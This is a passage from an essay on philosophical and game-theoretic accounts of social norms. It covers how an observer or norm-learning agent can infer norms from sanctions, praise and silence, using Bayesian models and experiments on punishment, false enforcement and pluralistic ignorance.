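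Lewis's account doesn't cover all norms, as tipping shows. A customer may prefer to keep her money while everyone else tips, and she does not tip to coordinate with them. In *Emergence In the Loop*, Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini make the related objection that theories that treat norms as conventions may explain the benefits of fair behaviour, but not whether each agent discovered those benefits alone or gave in to outside pressure. Lewis's defenders can fairly reply that he was analysing conventions and never claimed that every norm is one.

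### Bicchieri's conditional preferences

Cristina Bicchieri builds her account around cases like tipping, where self-interest pulls against the norm. She sets it out in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if a large enough part of the population meets these conditions:

- Each person knows that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type.
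- Each prefers to follow it in those situations, on condition that both of the following hold.
  - *Empirical expectations:* she believes that enough other people follow it.
  - *Normative expectations:* she believes that enough other people expect her to follow it. Some people also need to believe that the others want them to follow it and may sanction them.

"Expect" can mean either to predict that someone will do a thing or to think that she ought to. Bicchieri reserves "normative expectations" for beliefs about obligation. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe empirical expectations as beliefs about what people will do, and normative expectations as beliefs about what people believe one ought to do.

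A norm differs from a habit such as toothbrushing because people's preference for following it depends on what they expect others to do. Bicchieri, for example, would not ask for a salary that matched her education if she expected her colleagues to go by seniority.

She shows the effect of a norm with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In her version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The table shows how three types of player rank the outcomes.

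| Outcome for the player | Payoff | Selfish player | Benevolent player | Norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | Second | Best | Best |
| Only the player defects | 4 | Best | Worst | Third |
| Both defect | 1 | Third | Second | Second |
| Only the player cooperates | 0 | Worst | Third | Worst |

The selfish player defects whatever the other does. The norm follower wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem when two norm followers meet. Unlike the benevolent player, the norm follower would rather defect than cooperate with a defector, so norm-following can collapse when people stop trusting one another to comply.

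A norm can exist even when nobody follows it, because people's preference for following it is conditional. For a norm to exist, Bicchieri requires that many people would follow the rule if their expectations were met, but not that many actually do. The Ik, for example, had a norm of sharing that they took pains to avoid.

A critic might object that Bicchieri's definition excludes rules people follow unconditionally. Imagine a village where everyone refuses to eat meat, whatever the neighbours do, and shuns anyone who eats it. The villagers plainly hold one another to a standard, but their preferences don't depend on expectations, so Bicchieri would call the standard a moral rule rather than a social norm. Her definition is meant to predict when compliance will change, and these villagers would not start eating meat because a few neighbours did. She discusses the related question of social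 and personal norms in *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior* (Bicchieri, 2010), which answers commentators on the book. Her distinction is sensible for predicting behaviour, but the villagers would shun a newcomer who ate meat whichever term we used for their standard.

### Attitudes and recognised prescriptions

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood drop the conditional preference. They propose that an informal norm exists in a group when a significant proportion of the members have the corresponding normative attitudes and a significant proportion know that many others have them. For a tipping norm, these attitudes include thinking that one must tip and resenting people who don't. A norm can therefore survive in a group even if no member complies with it. The meatless village has a norm on this account, provided that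 the villagers know one another's views.

The hardest case for Brennan and colleagues is a rule that people keep up without believing in it. Bicchieri describes a community in which most women dislike wearing a veil but each believes the others think she ought to. Each may take the others' veils as a sign of sincere conviction and so wear her own. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri also reports a survey from the early 1970s in which every Oregon landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

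If hardly anyone has the attitude, Brennan and colleagues' conditions are not met, even though people comply and may punish those who do not. A defender can say that the group only seems to have a norm and that its members are wrong about one another's attitudes. That would help explain why such a rule can collapse quickly once people start talking honestly. It is less convincing to someone who still faces punishment for breaking the rule, such as a woman who leaves her veil at home.

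Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on cognition and social simulation in Rome, argued that a norm is a prescription that works by being recognised as a norm. In *Emergence In the Loop*, which Conte co-wrote, an agent first comes to believe that a norm requires or forbids something, and then that the norm applies to agents like itself. It may then form a goal of complying, which it weighs against its other goals, so it can recognise a norm and still break it. Conte and others later built an agent program called EMIL-A based on this view.

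Andrighetto and colleagues intend their theory to place norms between convention and coercion. A private person's order may force someone to act, but they deny that it is a norm, however strong the threat behind it. The prescription has to come from a source that people regard as legitimate. They think norms can govern beliefs and feelings as well as actions, as when a child is told that it ought to be ashamed.

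Defining a norm as whatever people believe to be a norm can seem circular, because it leaves unclear what they believe. Andrighetto and colleagues admit that they had not yet said what makes a source normative, and call the question crucial. One possible reply is that a banknote is money partly because people take it to be money, and the concept of money is still useful. But economists can also explain what money does, and the theory of norms needs a comparable account of legitimacy before a newcomer can use it to work out whose orders count.

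### Five awkward cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on cases where behaviour, enforcement and belief come apart:

- **Driving on the right.** Nearly everyone does it, and drivers object to anyone who doesn't.
- **A speed limit that most drivers break.** The police fine some of them, but other drivers do not mind speeding.
- **A dress rule that nobody privately endorses.** Everybody follows it and criticises those who don't, because each person thinks that the others believe in it.
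- **A bully's demands.** One pupil takes his classmates' lunch money and hits anyone who refuses.
- **A rule that nobody ever breaks.** Nobody in living memory has dug up a grave, and people would be horrified if somebody did.

The verdicts below come from applying each account to the cases. Bicchieri and Leibo et al. both discuss driving on the right, but most of the other verdicts are inferred from the accounts' definitions.

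| Account | Driving on the right | Ignored speed limit | Unendorsed dress rule | Bully's demands | Unbroken rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | Rule | Valid law, but drivers do not accept it as their own rule | Rule, if people treat it as a shared standard | No rule | Rule, if people would treat a breach as a fault |
| Hadfield and Weingast | Norm | No, since other drivers do not help to enforce it | Norm | No norm | Norm, if the prospect of punishment deters people |
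| Leibo and colleagues | Convention and norm | Norm, if fines form a conventional pattern | Norm | No norm | Norm, if praise or talk keeps the disapproval alive |
| Lewis | Convention | No convention | No convention, if people would rather others stopped | No convention | Convention only if people follow it because others do |
| Bicchieri | Convention, not a social norm | Social norm only if enough drivers would comply given the right expectations | Social norm | No norm | Social norm if compliance is conditional, otherwise a moral rule |
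| Brennan and colleagues | Norm | Norm only if many drivers think they ought to comply, and know that others do | No norm | No norm | Norm, if people know of one another's disapproval |
| Conte and Castelfranchi | Norm, if drivers recognise a prescription | Norm that drivers recognise and break | Norm, if people believe that there is one | No norm | Norm, if people believe that digging is forbidden |

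All seven accounts exclude the bully, but for different reasons, and the differences matter if he finds helpers. Once most of the school punishes pupils who keep their lunch money, Hadfield and Weingast's conditions seem much closer to being met. But for Conte and Castelfranchi, the demand remains coercion as long as the pupils see it only as the gang's will.

The accounts disagree about the speed limit because it is a law. Adams stresses that for Hart a legal rule can be valid even if everybody ignores it. A by-law is valid because a statute authorises it, the statute is valid because Parliament passed it, and the courts accept that what Parliament passes is law. Only that last rule has to exist in practice, and only among officials. A newcomer who watched the traffic for a year would see no sign that drivers accept the limit, but she could find it in a book or on a road sign.

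When a rule is never broken, behaviour gives an observer almost no evidence of whether it is a norm. Bicchieri argues that when people obey a prohibition, an observer usually cannot tell whether they do so because of a norm without finding out what they believe and expect. For example, people may leave graves undisturbed simply because nobody has ever wanted to dig them up. Hadfield and Weingast's approach helps explain why the observer would see no punishment either, since a threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out.

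### What an observer should look for

Hart, Hadfield and Weingast, and Leibo and colleagues all look for more than one person's anger at an act. For Hart, a complaint that mentions only the deviation suggests a rule, and so does an offender who apologises or offers an excuse instead of asking why anyone else should care. Hadfield and Weingast look at whether bystanders agree about which acts are wrong and join in against the offender. Leibo and colleagues look for strangers who react alike because others have reacted that way before.

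Lewis's account suggests asking whether people would gladly switch if everyone else did. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967, no sensible driver wanted to stay on the left once the others had changed sides. Bicchieri's account requires the observer to find out whether people would behave differently if they had different beliefs about what others do and approve of, and she has developed questionnaires and experiments for this. To apply Brennan and colleagues' account, the observer needs to know what people privately think and what they know of one another's views. On Conte and Castelfranchi's account, talk of what one "must" do is a useful sign of a norm, especially when people attribute the demand to something other than the speaker's own wishes.

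How much an observer needs to find out depends on why she is asking. In the town with the dress rule, a newcomer who only wants to stay out of trouble can go by people's reactions and dress like everyone else. If she wants to know whether the rule will last, she has to learn what people think of it in private, because they may stop following it once a few neighbours admit to one another that they have always disliked it.

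## Why approval and disapproval are taken as evidence of a norm

Theorists disagree about what a norm is, but most give an observer some reason to watch how people react when somebody breaks one. Researchers who build norm-identifying agents often start with these reactions. In the simulated park of Savarimuthu and colleagues, agents give feedback on each other's behaviour through signalling actions, such as shouting at someone who drops litter.

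Biologists and economists use "signal" differently, to mean something that advertises the sender's own quality. A peacock's tail shows peahens that he is a desirable mate, and a degree shows an employer that an applicant has the skills for a job. The onlooker in the park instead learns what another agent thinks of littering, and that agent may never have littered.

Shouting, public shaming and fines are the usual examples of disapproval, and praise is the usual example of approval. People may also state the norm outright, as when a waiter says "You must leave a tip here." Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, sort reactions by how explicit they are. In their example, Becka goes to a café with symptoms of Covid-19. Alice reports her, and Becka has to go into quarantine, which is a sanction. Charlie warns her that she will end up in quarantine if she goes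 out in public while ill, which they call a "tell". David is cold towards her, and she takes this as a comment on her sniffling, which they call a "hint", though they admit that she may have misread him. Other customers who notice any of these reactions can also learn from them.

In their simulation, an agent treats a tell as a possible future penalty and gives it half the weight of a real one. A hint gets 30 per cent of the weight of a real penalty. These weights are design choices about how strongly each reaction deters. But for a newcomer trying to learn the rule, Charlie's warning may be more useful than Alice's report, because Charlie names the behaviour.

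*(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* (Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes punishment that only makes an act less rewarding from punishment that is also used to tell the offender and the public that the act violates a norm. It calls only the second kind a "sanction", and cites simulations in which norms spread faster when penalties carried this message. An onlooker often can't tell the two apart, since a fine looks much the same whatever the person imposing it meant to communicate.

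### Recognising disapproval before knowing the rule

A newcomer can learn from a reaction only if it can recognise disapproval before it knows the rule. If it had to know about tipping to realise that the waiter was objecting to something, his shout could not help it discover the norm. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) assumes, as Savarimuthu and colleagues do, that agents already have this ability, and defends the assumption with everyday cases. We can see that someone who is shouting and gesturing is displeased even if we can't hear the conversation. When a policeman hands out a ticket, we know that he has detected a violation even if we don't know which.

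According to *AI for identifying social norm violation*, norms may vary a great deal between cultures, but people respond to violations with a limited range of emotions. This helps a newcomer, which could use what it learned about angry faces in one society to recognise disapproval in another. It could still make mistakes, as the anthropologist Jean Briggs did when she misread her Inuit hosts' warnings.

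*A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* (Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess, 2015) tested this ability on 1,135 people in Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States. Participants imagined they were guests at the tea ceremony of an old charitable order, and saw three photographs for eight seconds each. In the first two, members of the order held the cup in the same way, for instance with both hands, while the others looked on with neutral faces. In the third, a member held the cup differently, and the onlookers looked angry, sad or neutral.

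Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how far the group saw the last drinker as violating its norms and conventions. The average was 3.82 when the onlookers looked angry, 3.17 when they looked sad and 2.24 when they looked neutral. Hareli and colleagues explain this order by arguing that anger suggests somebody did something wrong, whereas sadness suggests only that something unwelcome happened.

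The participants had also described how to behave in the spirit of the group, and far fewer of them got that right: 48 per cent in Germany, about 30 per cent in Israel and the United States, and 15 per cent in Greece. Yet the Greek participants rated a violation just as likely as the German and Israeli participants did. Many of them had evidently noticed that something was wrong without working out what it was, which a newcomer needs to be able to do.

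The setting made the task easier than it would be in a café. People who know they are watching a traditional ceremony expect it to have rules, which may be why even neutral faces scored well above zero. The Greek participants treated sadness and anger as equally strong signs of a violation, so an agent trained on German reactions might miss some Greek ones.

Even infants make some use of anger directed at other people. In *Emotional Eavesdropping*, Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007) had 18-month-olds watch one adult react, angrily or neutrally, to what another did with an object. When the infants then had a turn with the object, those who had seen the angry reaction were less likely to copy the action, but not if the angry adult had left or turned her back. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) also describe such hesitation in 15-month-olds. The infants may have learned only what annoyed this particular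 woman, and inferring a norm from her anger would take a further step.

Children who can read a reaction do not always act on it. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014) showed three-year-olds videos of four adults who each used a slow method to get a toy out of a box, and a fifth who used a quicker one. The four then responded to the fifth with approval, disapproval or neither. The children preferred the majority's method in all three conditions. This is weak evidence against learning from reactions, because each condition had only 11 children, and a child who wants a toy may care more about how to open the box than about what the group thinks of the method.

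### The argument from a reaction to a norm

The argument itself is short:

1. If a norm exists, people are fairly likely to react when somebody breaks it.
2. If no such norm exists, people seldom react in that way to the same act.
3. A reaction is therefore more probable if the norm exists than if it does not, so seeing one should make an observer more confident that it exists.

Good evidence supports the claim that people react to breaches. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* describes informal sanctions against violators as common across ages and cultures. An objection can be strong evidence of a norm even if people object to few breaches. If they object to one breach in ten, but would object to the same act only one time in a hundred if there were no norm, an objection is ten times as likely when the norm exists.

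The claim that such reactions are rare without a norm is easier to doubt, since people also shout out of spite, bad temper or self-interest. Andrighetto and colleagues don't settle why an agent signals. They suggest that it may have suffered a loss itself, or that it may be altruistic and want others to behave in a certain way. An agent could have either motive with or without a norm. The argument still holds if some shouting occurs without a norm, but how much is too much depends on the probabilities involved.

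### How much one reaction is worth

Cranefield and colleagues compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that the society has no norms at all. The odds of a candidate are its probability divided by the probability of that "no norms" hypothesis. After an observation *D*, Bayes' theorem gives

$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \dfrac{p(D \mid \text{norm})}{p(D \mid \text{no norms})}$.

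Their agents move step by step through a network of states, and an observer notes each step and whether a signal followed it. Three probabilities, which are the same throughout the society, determine how likely a signal is:

- $p_{obs}$ is the probability that somebody observes a breach.
- $p_{sanc}$ is the probability that an observed breach leads to a sanction.
- $p_{pun}$ is the probability that a step draws a punishment that has nothing to do with a norm, for instance because the punisher is malicious or has private values of its own.

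The observer cannot distinguish a sanction from one of these other punishments. The probability of what it sees at each step depends on whether the step would breach the candidate norm:

| | Signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|
| **The step breaches the norm** | $p_{pun} + (1 - p_{pun})\,p_{obs}\,p_{sanc}$ | $(1 - p_{pun})(1 - p_{obs}\,p_{sanc})$ |
| **The step does not breach it** | $p_{pun}$ | $1 - p_{pun}$ |

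The top left-hand entry has two parts because a signal can arise in two ways. Either someone punishes the agent for an unrelated reason, or nobody does but someone sees the breach and sanctions it. If the society has no norms, no step can breach one, so the bottom row applies to every step.

Dividing the top row by the bottom row gives the factor by which an apparent breach changes the odds. If a signal follows, the factor is

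$1 + p_{obs}\,p_{sanc}\,\dfrac{1 - p_{pun}}{p_{pun}}$,

and if none follows, it is $1 - p_{obs}\,p_{sanc}$. A step that complies with the candidate norm has a factor of 1 and leaves the odds alone, although another half of the model does learn from compliance.

Cranefield and colleagues set $p_{obs}$ and $p_{sanc}$ to 0.99 and $p_{pun}$ to 0.01 in their experiments. The first row below uses those values, and the other two represent less vigilant or more quarrelsome societies.

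| $p_{obs} \times p_{sanc}$ | $p_{pun}$ | Factor for a sanctioned breach | Factor for an unsanctioned breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 98 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With the experimental values, one sanctioned breach can nearly settle whether a norm exists, and so can one breach that nobody sanctions. A candidate norm that started at odds of 1 to 98 would have even odds after a single sanctioned breach. But these values describe a society in which somebody sees almost every breach and objects to almost every one they see, which is true of few cafés or parks.

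If people object to only a tenth of breaches, an objection is still good evidence of a norm, but silence is very weak evidence against one. It would take seven breaches in a row without an objection to halve the odds that the norm exists.

A rise in unrelated punishment also makes a shout weaker evidence of a norm. When $p_{pun}$ is 0.1 as well, a sanctioned breach less than doubles the odds of the norm. In the earlier example of a town with 200 behaviours, learning that a behaviour was common multiplied the odds that it was required by 2.7, because 90 per cent of the required behaviours were common and only a third of the others were. In a society where people often shout for unrelated reasons, a single shout may be weaker evidence of a norm than a widespread habit.

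### The café, with numbers

In the café, 40 of the 100 customers left no tip, and the waiter shouted at 10 of them. Five customers did not sit by the window, and nobody reacted. Suppose that the chance of a norm breach drawing a sanction, $p_{obs} \times p_{sanc}$, is 0.25, and that $p_{pun}$ is 0.01. Each sanctioned breach then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 25.75, and each unsanctioned breach multiplies them by 0.75.

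Each customer who left no tip counts as one breach of the candidate tipping norm. In the model, the breach occurs at the last step, since a customer might still tip until she leaves. Ten breaches drew a shout and thirty did not, so the odds change by a factor of

$25.75^{10} \times 0.75^{30} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{10}$.

The window seat has five unsanctioned breaches and no sanctioned ones, which gives $0.75^5 \approx 0.24$. Although frequency alone had suggested the opposite, the odds of a window norm fall to about a quarter of their original value, while the tipping norm becomes about 23 billion times more likely relative to "no norms".

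The five silences are less decisive than the other result. After them, a newcomer that began with even odds on a window norm would still give it a probability of about 19 per cent. It would take 16 silences to bring that down to about 1 per cent.

The factor of 23 billion for tipping depends on the assumed probabilities. One of them, 0.25, was chosen to suit the case, since it is also the share of non-tippers who heard a shout. Lowering it to 0.1 still leaves a factor of about a billion, but raising $p_{pun}$ from 0.01 to 0.1, with the other value back at 0.25, reduces the factor to about 23.

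The customers who did tip can help the newcomer choose between those values. If the waiter shouted at one customer in ten regardless of any norm, the chance that he would shout at none of the 60 tippers would be only about two in a thousand. The lower figure is therefore more reasonable, as long as his other reasons for shouting have nothing to do with tips. The model makes that assumption for everyone by treating unrelated punishment as equally likely at every step, but the assumption is wrong for a waiter who wants the money for himself.

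Enormous odds against "no norms" also don't mean that the newcomer has found the right norm. Suppose the ten customers who heard a shout had also ordered only coffee, and another 40 customers ordered only coffee without hearing a shout. The same ten shouts would then multiply the odds for a norm against ordering only coffee by more than a billion. The evidence still favours tipping, but only by about 18 to 1, because ten more breaches of the coffee norm went unsanctioned. Cranefield and colleagues start all candidates at the same odds and then rank them, so they would rank tipping above coffee. The newcomer should keep both in mind until it has seen more customers who break one of the candidate norms but not the other.

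### Why praise is weaker evidence than blame

The model has only a negative signal. Counting praise for an action in the same way as blame for omitting it would be a mistake. People seldom blame one another for not doing something they regard as optional, so blame is much more likely where there is an obligation. But they often praise optional acts, including those that go well beyond duty, such as running a marathon for charity.

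Praise can even be evidence against an obligation. Hareli and colleagues note that people are unlikely to remark on behaviour that conforms to a norm. People don't usually congratulate a customer on paying the bill, for example. Suppose that the waiter would praise 5 per cent of tippers if tipping were required, and 10 per cent if it were purely a kindness. Each instance of praise would then halve the odds that the café requires a tip.

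Praise is still direct evidence that somebody approves of an action, and it makes a norm against that action less likely. People also sometimes praise what they require. Parents praise a small child for saying "thank you" but would scold an older one for forgetting, so an observer should note who is praised as well as what for.

The best way to check whether praise is evidence of a norm is to see what happens to people who don't do what was praised. If the waiter warmly thanks a customer for an enormous tip, the newcomer should watch how he treats a customer who leaves the usual amount and one who leaves nothing.

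## When disapproval, or its absence, misleads the observer

Ten shouts made the café's tipping norm about 23 billion times more likely relative to "no norms", but that figure relies on Cranefield and colleagues' assumption that private reasons for shouting are unrelated to the customer's behaviour. The waiter earns more when customers tip, so he might shout at those who leave nothing even if nobody else in the café thought tipping was required.

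Suppose a waiter would shout at 25 per cent of non-tippers if the café had a tipping norm and at 20 per cent if it did not, because he wants the money either way. Each shout then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.25, and each silence multiplies them by about 0.94. Ten shouts and thirty silences together multiply the odds by about 1.3, so the observer learns almost nothing from them.

The sixty tippers who heard no shouting are not evidence of a norm, because a waiter who wanted tips for himself would not shout at them either. One man did all the shouting, so the ten shouts are strong evidence that he minds, but little better than one shout as evidence that anyone else does.

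An observer can do better by considering from the start that disapproval may reflect a private wish rather than a norm. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) does this in a scenario about littering. Seeing someone litter made a norm against it seem less likely, and seeing a second person enforce the norm made it seem more likely. Enforcement also raised the estimated likelihood of a private desire. An observer who hears the waiter shouting should likewise consider a private desire more likely.

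Some reactions that closely follow a behaviour are not objections to it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) points out that drivers honk to admonish one another but also to warn of danger. Locals can usually tell which from the context. A newcomer who hears a horn whenever a car drifts across the road may not know whether the other drivers are angry or frightened.

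People may also frown at something just because it breaks a pattern. Gollwitzer (2022), in *Deviancy aversion and social norms*, reports that heightening people's dislike of broken patterns made them feel worse about norm violations, though it did not convincingly change their beliefs about the norms. If customers in the café frown at the one person who sits at the back, they may only dislike the irregularity. An observer who treats the crowded window tables and the frowns as independent evidence of a norm would then be counting the same pattern twice.

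### Punishing people for being generous

In some experiments, people pay to punish others whose actions benefited them. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds, and in each round every player received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token contributed paid every member 0.4 tokens, so it cost the contributor a net 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. Each player finished the round with 20 tokens if everybody kept theirs, and 32 if everybody contributed them all.

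The groups played once without punishment and once with it. With punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the punished player three, and players did not learn who had punished them.

Players in all 16 cities punished people who had contributed less than they had. Surprisingly often, they also punished people who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. This was rare in Boston, but in some cities players punished generous members as harshly as free riders. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities, ordered from least to most antisocial punishment.

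| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the increase was only weakly significant in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other 5. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

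In most of the cities, players who punished generous contributors were more likely to be taking revenge than enforcing a rule against contributing too much. Players did more of this antisocial punishing after a round in which others had punished them, and the effect was highly significant in seven cities. Because punishment was anonymous, they had to guess who had punished them, and generous players were the obvious suspects. An observer who assumes that each punishment responds to what the target has just done will miss its cause in the previous round, and might conclude that players in Muscat had a rule against contributing too much.

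Herrmann and colleagues also consider motives that come closer to a norm. Some players may punish anybody who stands out because they want everyone to behave alike. Others may resent a high contributor as a do-gooder who makes them look bad. If most players in a city shared that resentment and expected it of one another, the observer would be right to infer a rule against standing out. However, in most cities antisocial punishment was lighter the more its target had contributed. This counts against the reading, because players enforcing a rule against generosity should have punished the most generous hardest.

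Herrmann and colleagues compared their results from the cities with national surveys that asked how far people could justify tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Antisocial punishment was harsher in societies more tolerant of these offences and in those with a weaker rule of law. These correlations between student groups and national averages can't establish the cause. But if they hold more widely, punishment is a poorer guide to a norm of cooperation where that norm is weak.

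### Enforcing a rule without believing in it

A person who enforces a rule in public may privately reject it. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, showed this with 52 students who thought they were taking part in a wine tasting. All three samples of non-alcoholic wine came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to one. Each student first saw the grades of four other tasters, who were simulated by a computer. These four gave wine A high grades and wine B, which was identical, low ones. On average, they graded B below the wine with vinegar. Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 also rated B below A. Then a fifth simulated taster gave A and B the same grade.

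The students then graded one another's skill as tasters, half of them publicly and half anonymously. Students who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter lower than they graded the conformists if their grades were public, but favoured the dissenter if their grades were anonymous. Students who had not conformed favoured the dissenter in both conditions.

The researchers found a similar pattern with 76 students who graded an essay supposedly written by a Harvard philosopher. The essay was part of a hoax that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. Students who graded it in private gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4, while students who had first seen four favourable grades gave it 2.73. Those who had praised the essay then marked down the lone critic in public, but in private they graded the critic about the same as the other graders.

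Willer and colleagues think people who conform against their own opinion criticise dissenters to prove that they are sincere. A student who has praised a bad essay to fit in worries that the others can tell, and criticising a dissenter is what a true believer would do. This seems to convince observers. In a third experiment, 45 students read about somebody who had praised the same essay, and guessed what he had thought of it in private. Their average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if he had also given a critic of the essay a low mark, and 6.31 if he had not. If so, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, an onlooker will think someone who enforces a norm is more committed to it than a bystander who does not take that trouble, even when the enforcer is more likely to have broken it in private.

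These were small experiments, and the students faced no penalty for criticising somebody. Willer and colleagues also acknowledge that the quality of a wine is not a rule of conduct. The effect did not appear in a pilot with 18 people, where the simulated tasters praised wine with vinegar in it and the participants disagreed. People probably enforce an opinion they do not hold only if they are somewhat unsure of their own or under much more pressure than a laboratory can apply.

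An observer of the wine tasting could correctly infer that dissent was risky, but would have been wrong to infer that the people who punished it believed what they said. Theorists disagree about whether such a group has a norm, as they do about the dress rule that nobody endorses. Either way, a newcomer who reports that the group approves of the rule will be mistaken.

A newcomer also cannot dismiss disapproval as evidence of a norm just because the person expressing it breaks the rule too. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports that people who cooperated only under the threat of punishment still punished low contributors about as much as those who were willing to cooperate anyway. Similarly, if a man litters in a park but shouts at others for littering, the park may well have a norm against it.

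### Breaches that nobody challenges

Silence misleads in the other direction, since people often see a norm broken and do nothing. In *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) tested this in the main subway station in Athens by having people litter in front of passengers or block the walking side of an escalator. The station was so busy that passengers had little to gain from correcting a stranger they would never meet again. Some objected anyway, men more often than women, but most did not. Passengers were also less likely to object to a breach of the better-known norm, so the number of objections was a bad guide to how widely people held it.

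Researchers later repeated the littering experiment in Bern, Zurich and New York. They found more enforcement in the Swiss cities than in New York, but less in all three than is usual in the laboratory, and people tended to prefer subtle forms of it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, concludes that city dwellers sometimes intervene, but seldom where the surroundings have already deteriorated. A newcomer to a dirty station therefore sees a lot of litter and hears few objections. Both observations suggest that nobody minds, although people in a clean station across town may hold the same norm and voice it.

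Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, found that people were no more likely to punish a serious breach than a minor one. According to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, the team littered at German train stations, dropping either a coffee cup or a coffee cup and a bag of rubbish. Travellers were no more likely to confront the offender or withhold help from them after the larger offence, but their fear of retaliation did increase. Someone who will drop a bag of rubbish in front of strangers may be more dangerous to confront than someone who drops a cup.

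Withheld help is easy to miss as a sanction, because a traveller who walks past somebody in difficulty may just be late for a train. The newcomer could recognise it only by comparing how often people help someone who has littered with how often they help someone who has not. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* finds that people choose between open and indirect punishment based partly on the risk of retaliation, their emotions and how much they would gain from changing the offender's behaviour. It also mentions that bystanders often fail to intervene even when the offence is severe. Silence is therefore especially weak evidence that no norm exists when the offender is powerful or frightening. For example, a newcomer who watched only how people treat the boss would think that an office had hardly any norms.

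People also take time to object. Przepiorka and Berger (2016), in *The Sanctioning Dilemma*, had somebody play music on a phone in an open train carriage and measured how long passengers took to object, if they did. An observer who got off after one stop would record a breach without a sanction, even if two minutes later a passenger told the offender to turn the music off.

In all these cases, the newcomer goes wrong by assuming too high a chance that a breach draws a visible reaction.

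### When people misread one another

The members of a society can misread silence too. In pluralistic ignorance, people know what they think but keep quiet because they expect disapproval. Each of the women who disliked the veil, for example, believed that the others thought she ought to wear it. This differs from simply following the crowd, as when a tourist picks the fuller of two restaurants because he thinks the other diners know more about the food than he does.

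The best-known example is drinking among students. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt about drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Most were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed others were. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly thought was the general view, while the women's did not.

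An observer at a party would see students drinking heavily and hear nobody object. Taking this silence for approval would repeat the students' own mistake. Asking a student what people here think about drinking would not help, because the student would sincerely give the wrong answer. Asking privately for the student's own view would work better. Even then, widespread discomfort with heavy drinking is not a norm against it, since nobody expects the others to hold back because of that discomfort.

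False enforcement can make such misunderstandings last. If people merely conform, one honest remark may be enough to bring the rule down, as when the child in Hans Christian Andersen's story laughs at the naked emperor. But if they also punish the child, others learn that honesty is punished, and support for the rule looks genuine. In a 2005 simulation by Centola, Willer and Macy, a very small number of true believers could spread conformity and enforcement through a population that did not share their belief. When the simulated agents could come to believe in the rule after conforming to it, however, the norm collapsed, because sincere converts did not need to prove their sincerity by punishing others.

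### Chimpanzees, whom nobody can ask

Asking people questions in private can reveal what their public behaviour hides, but researchers who study chimpanzees have only the behaviour. In *A Group-Specific Arbitrary Tradition in Chimpanzees* (2014), Edwin van Leeuwen, Katherine Cronin and Daniel Haun described a habit at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. A female called Julie repeatedly put a stiff blade of grass in her ear and left it there while she went about her day. Eight of the 12 chimpanzees in her group took up the habit, and some kept it up after she died. Neighbouring groups in much the same surroundings hardly ever did it.

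The grass that the chimpanzees wore in their ears served no visible purpose, so they almost certainly learned the habit from one another. It was common in one group and rare elsewhere, as a local norm would be, so an observer who only counted how many chimpanzees did it could not tell the difference. But there is no known case of a chimpanzee punishing another for not wearing grass, and on that evidence the habit was a fashion. Chimpanzees may show disapproval in ways that humans miss, as Jean Briggs missed her hosts' warnings, but nobody has a reason to believe they did so over the grass.

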